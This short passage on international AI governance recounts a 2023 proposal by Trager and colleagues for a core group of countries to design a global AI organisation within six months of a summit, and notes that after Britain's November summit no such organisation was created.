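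Trager and colleagues recommended something similar for AI in 2023. A core group from countries with and without frontier laboratories would manage the process and consult all UN members. If that took too long, a smaller group could start on its own. They wanted governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held the first AI safety summit that November, but governments did not set up the organisation.
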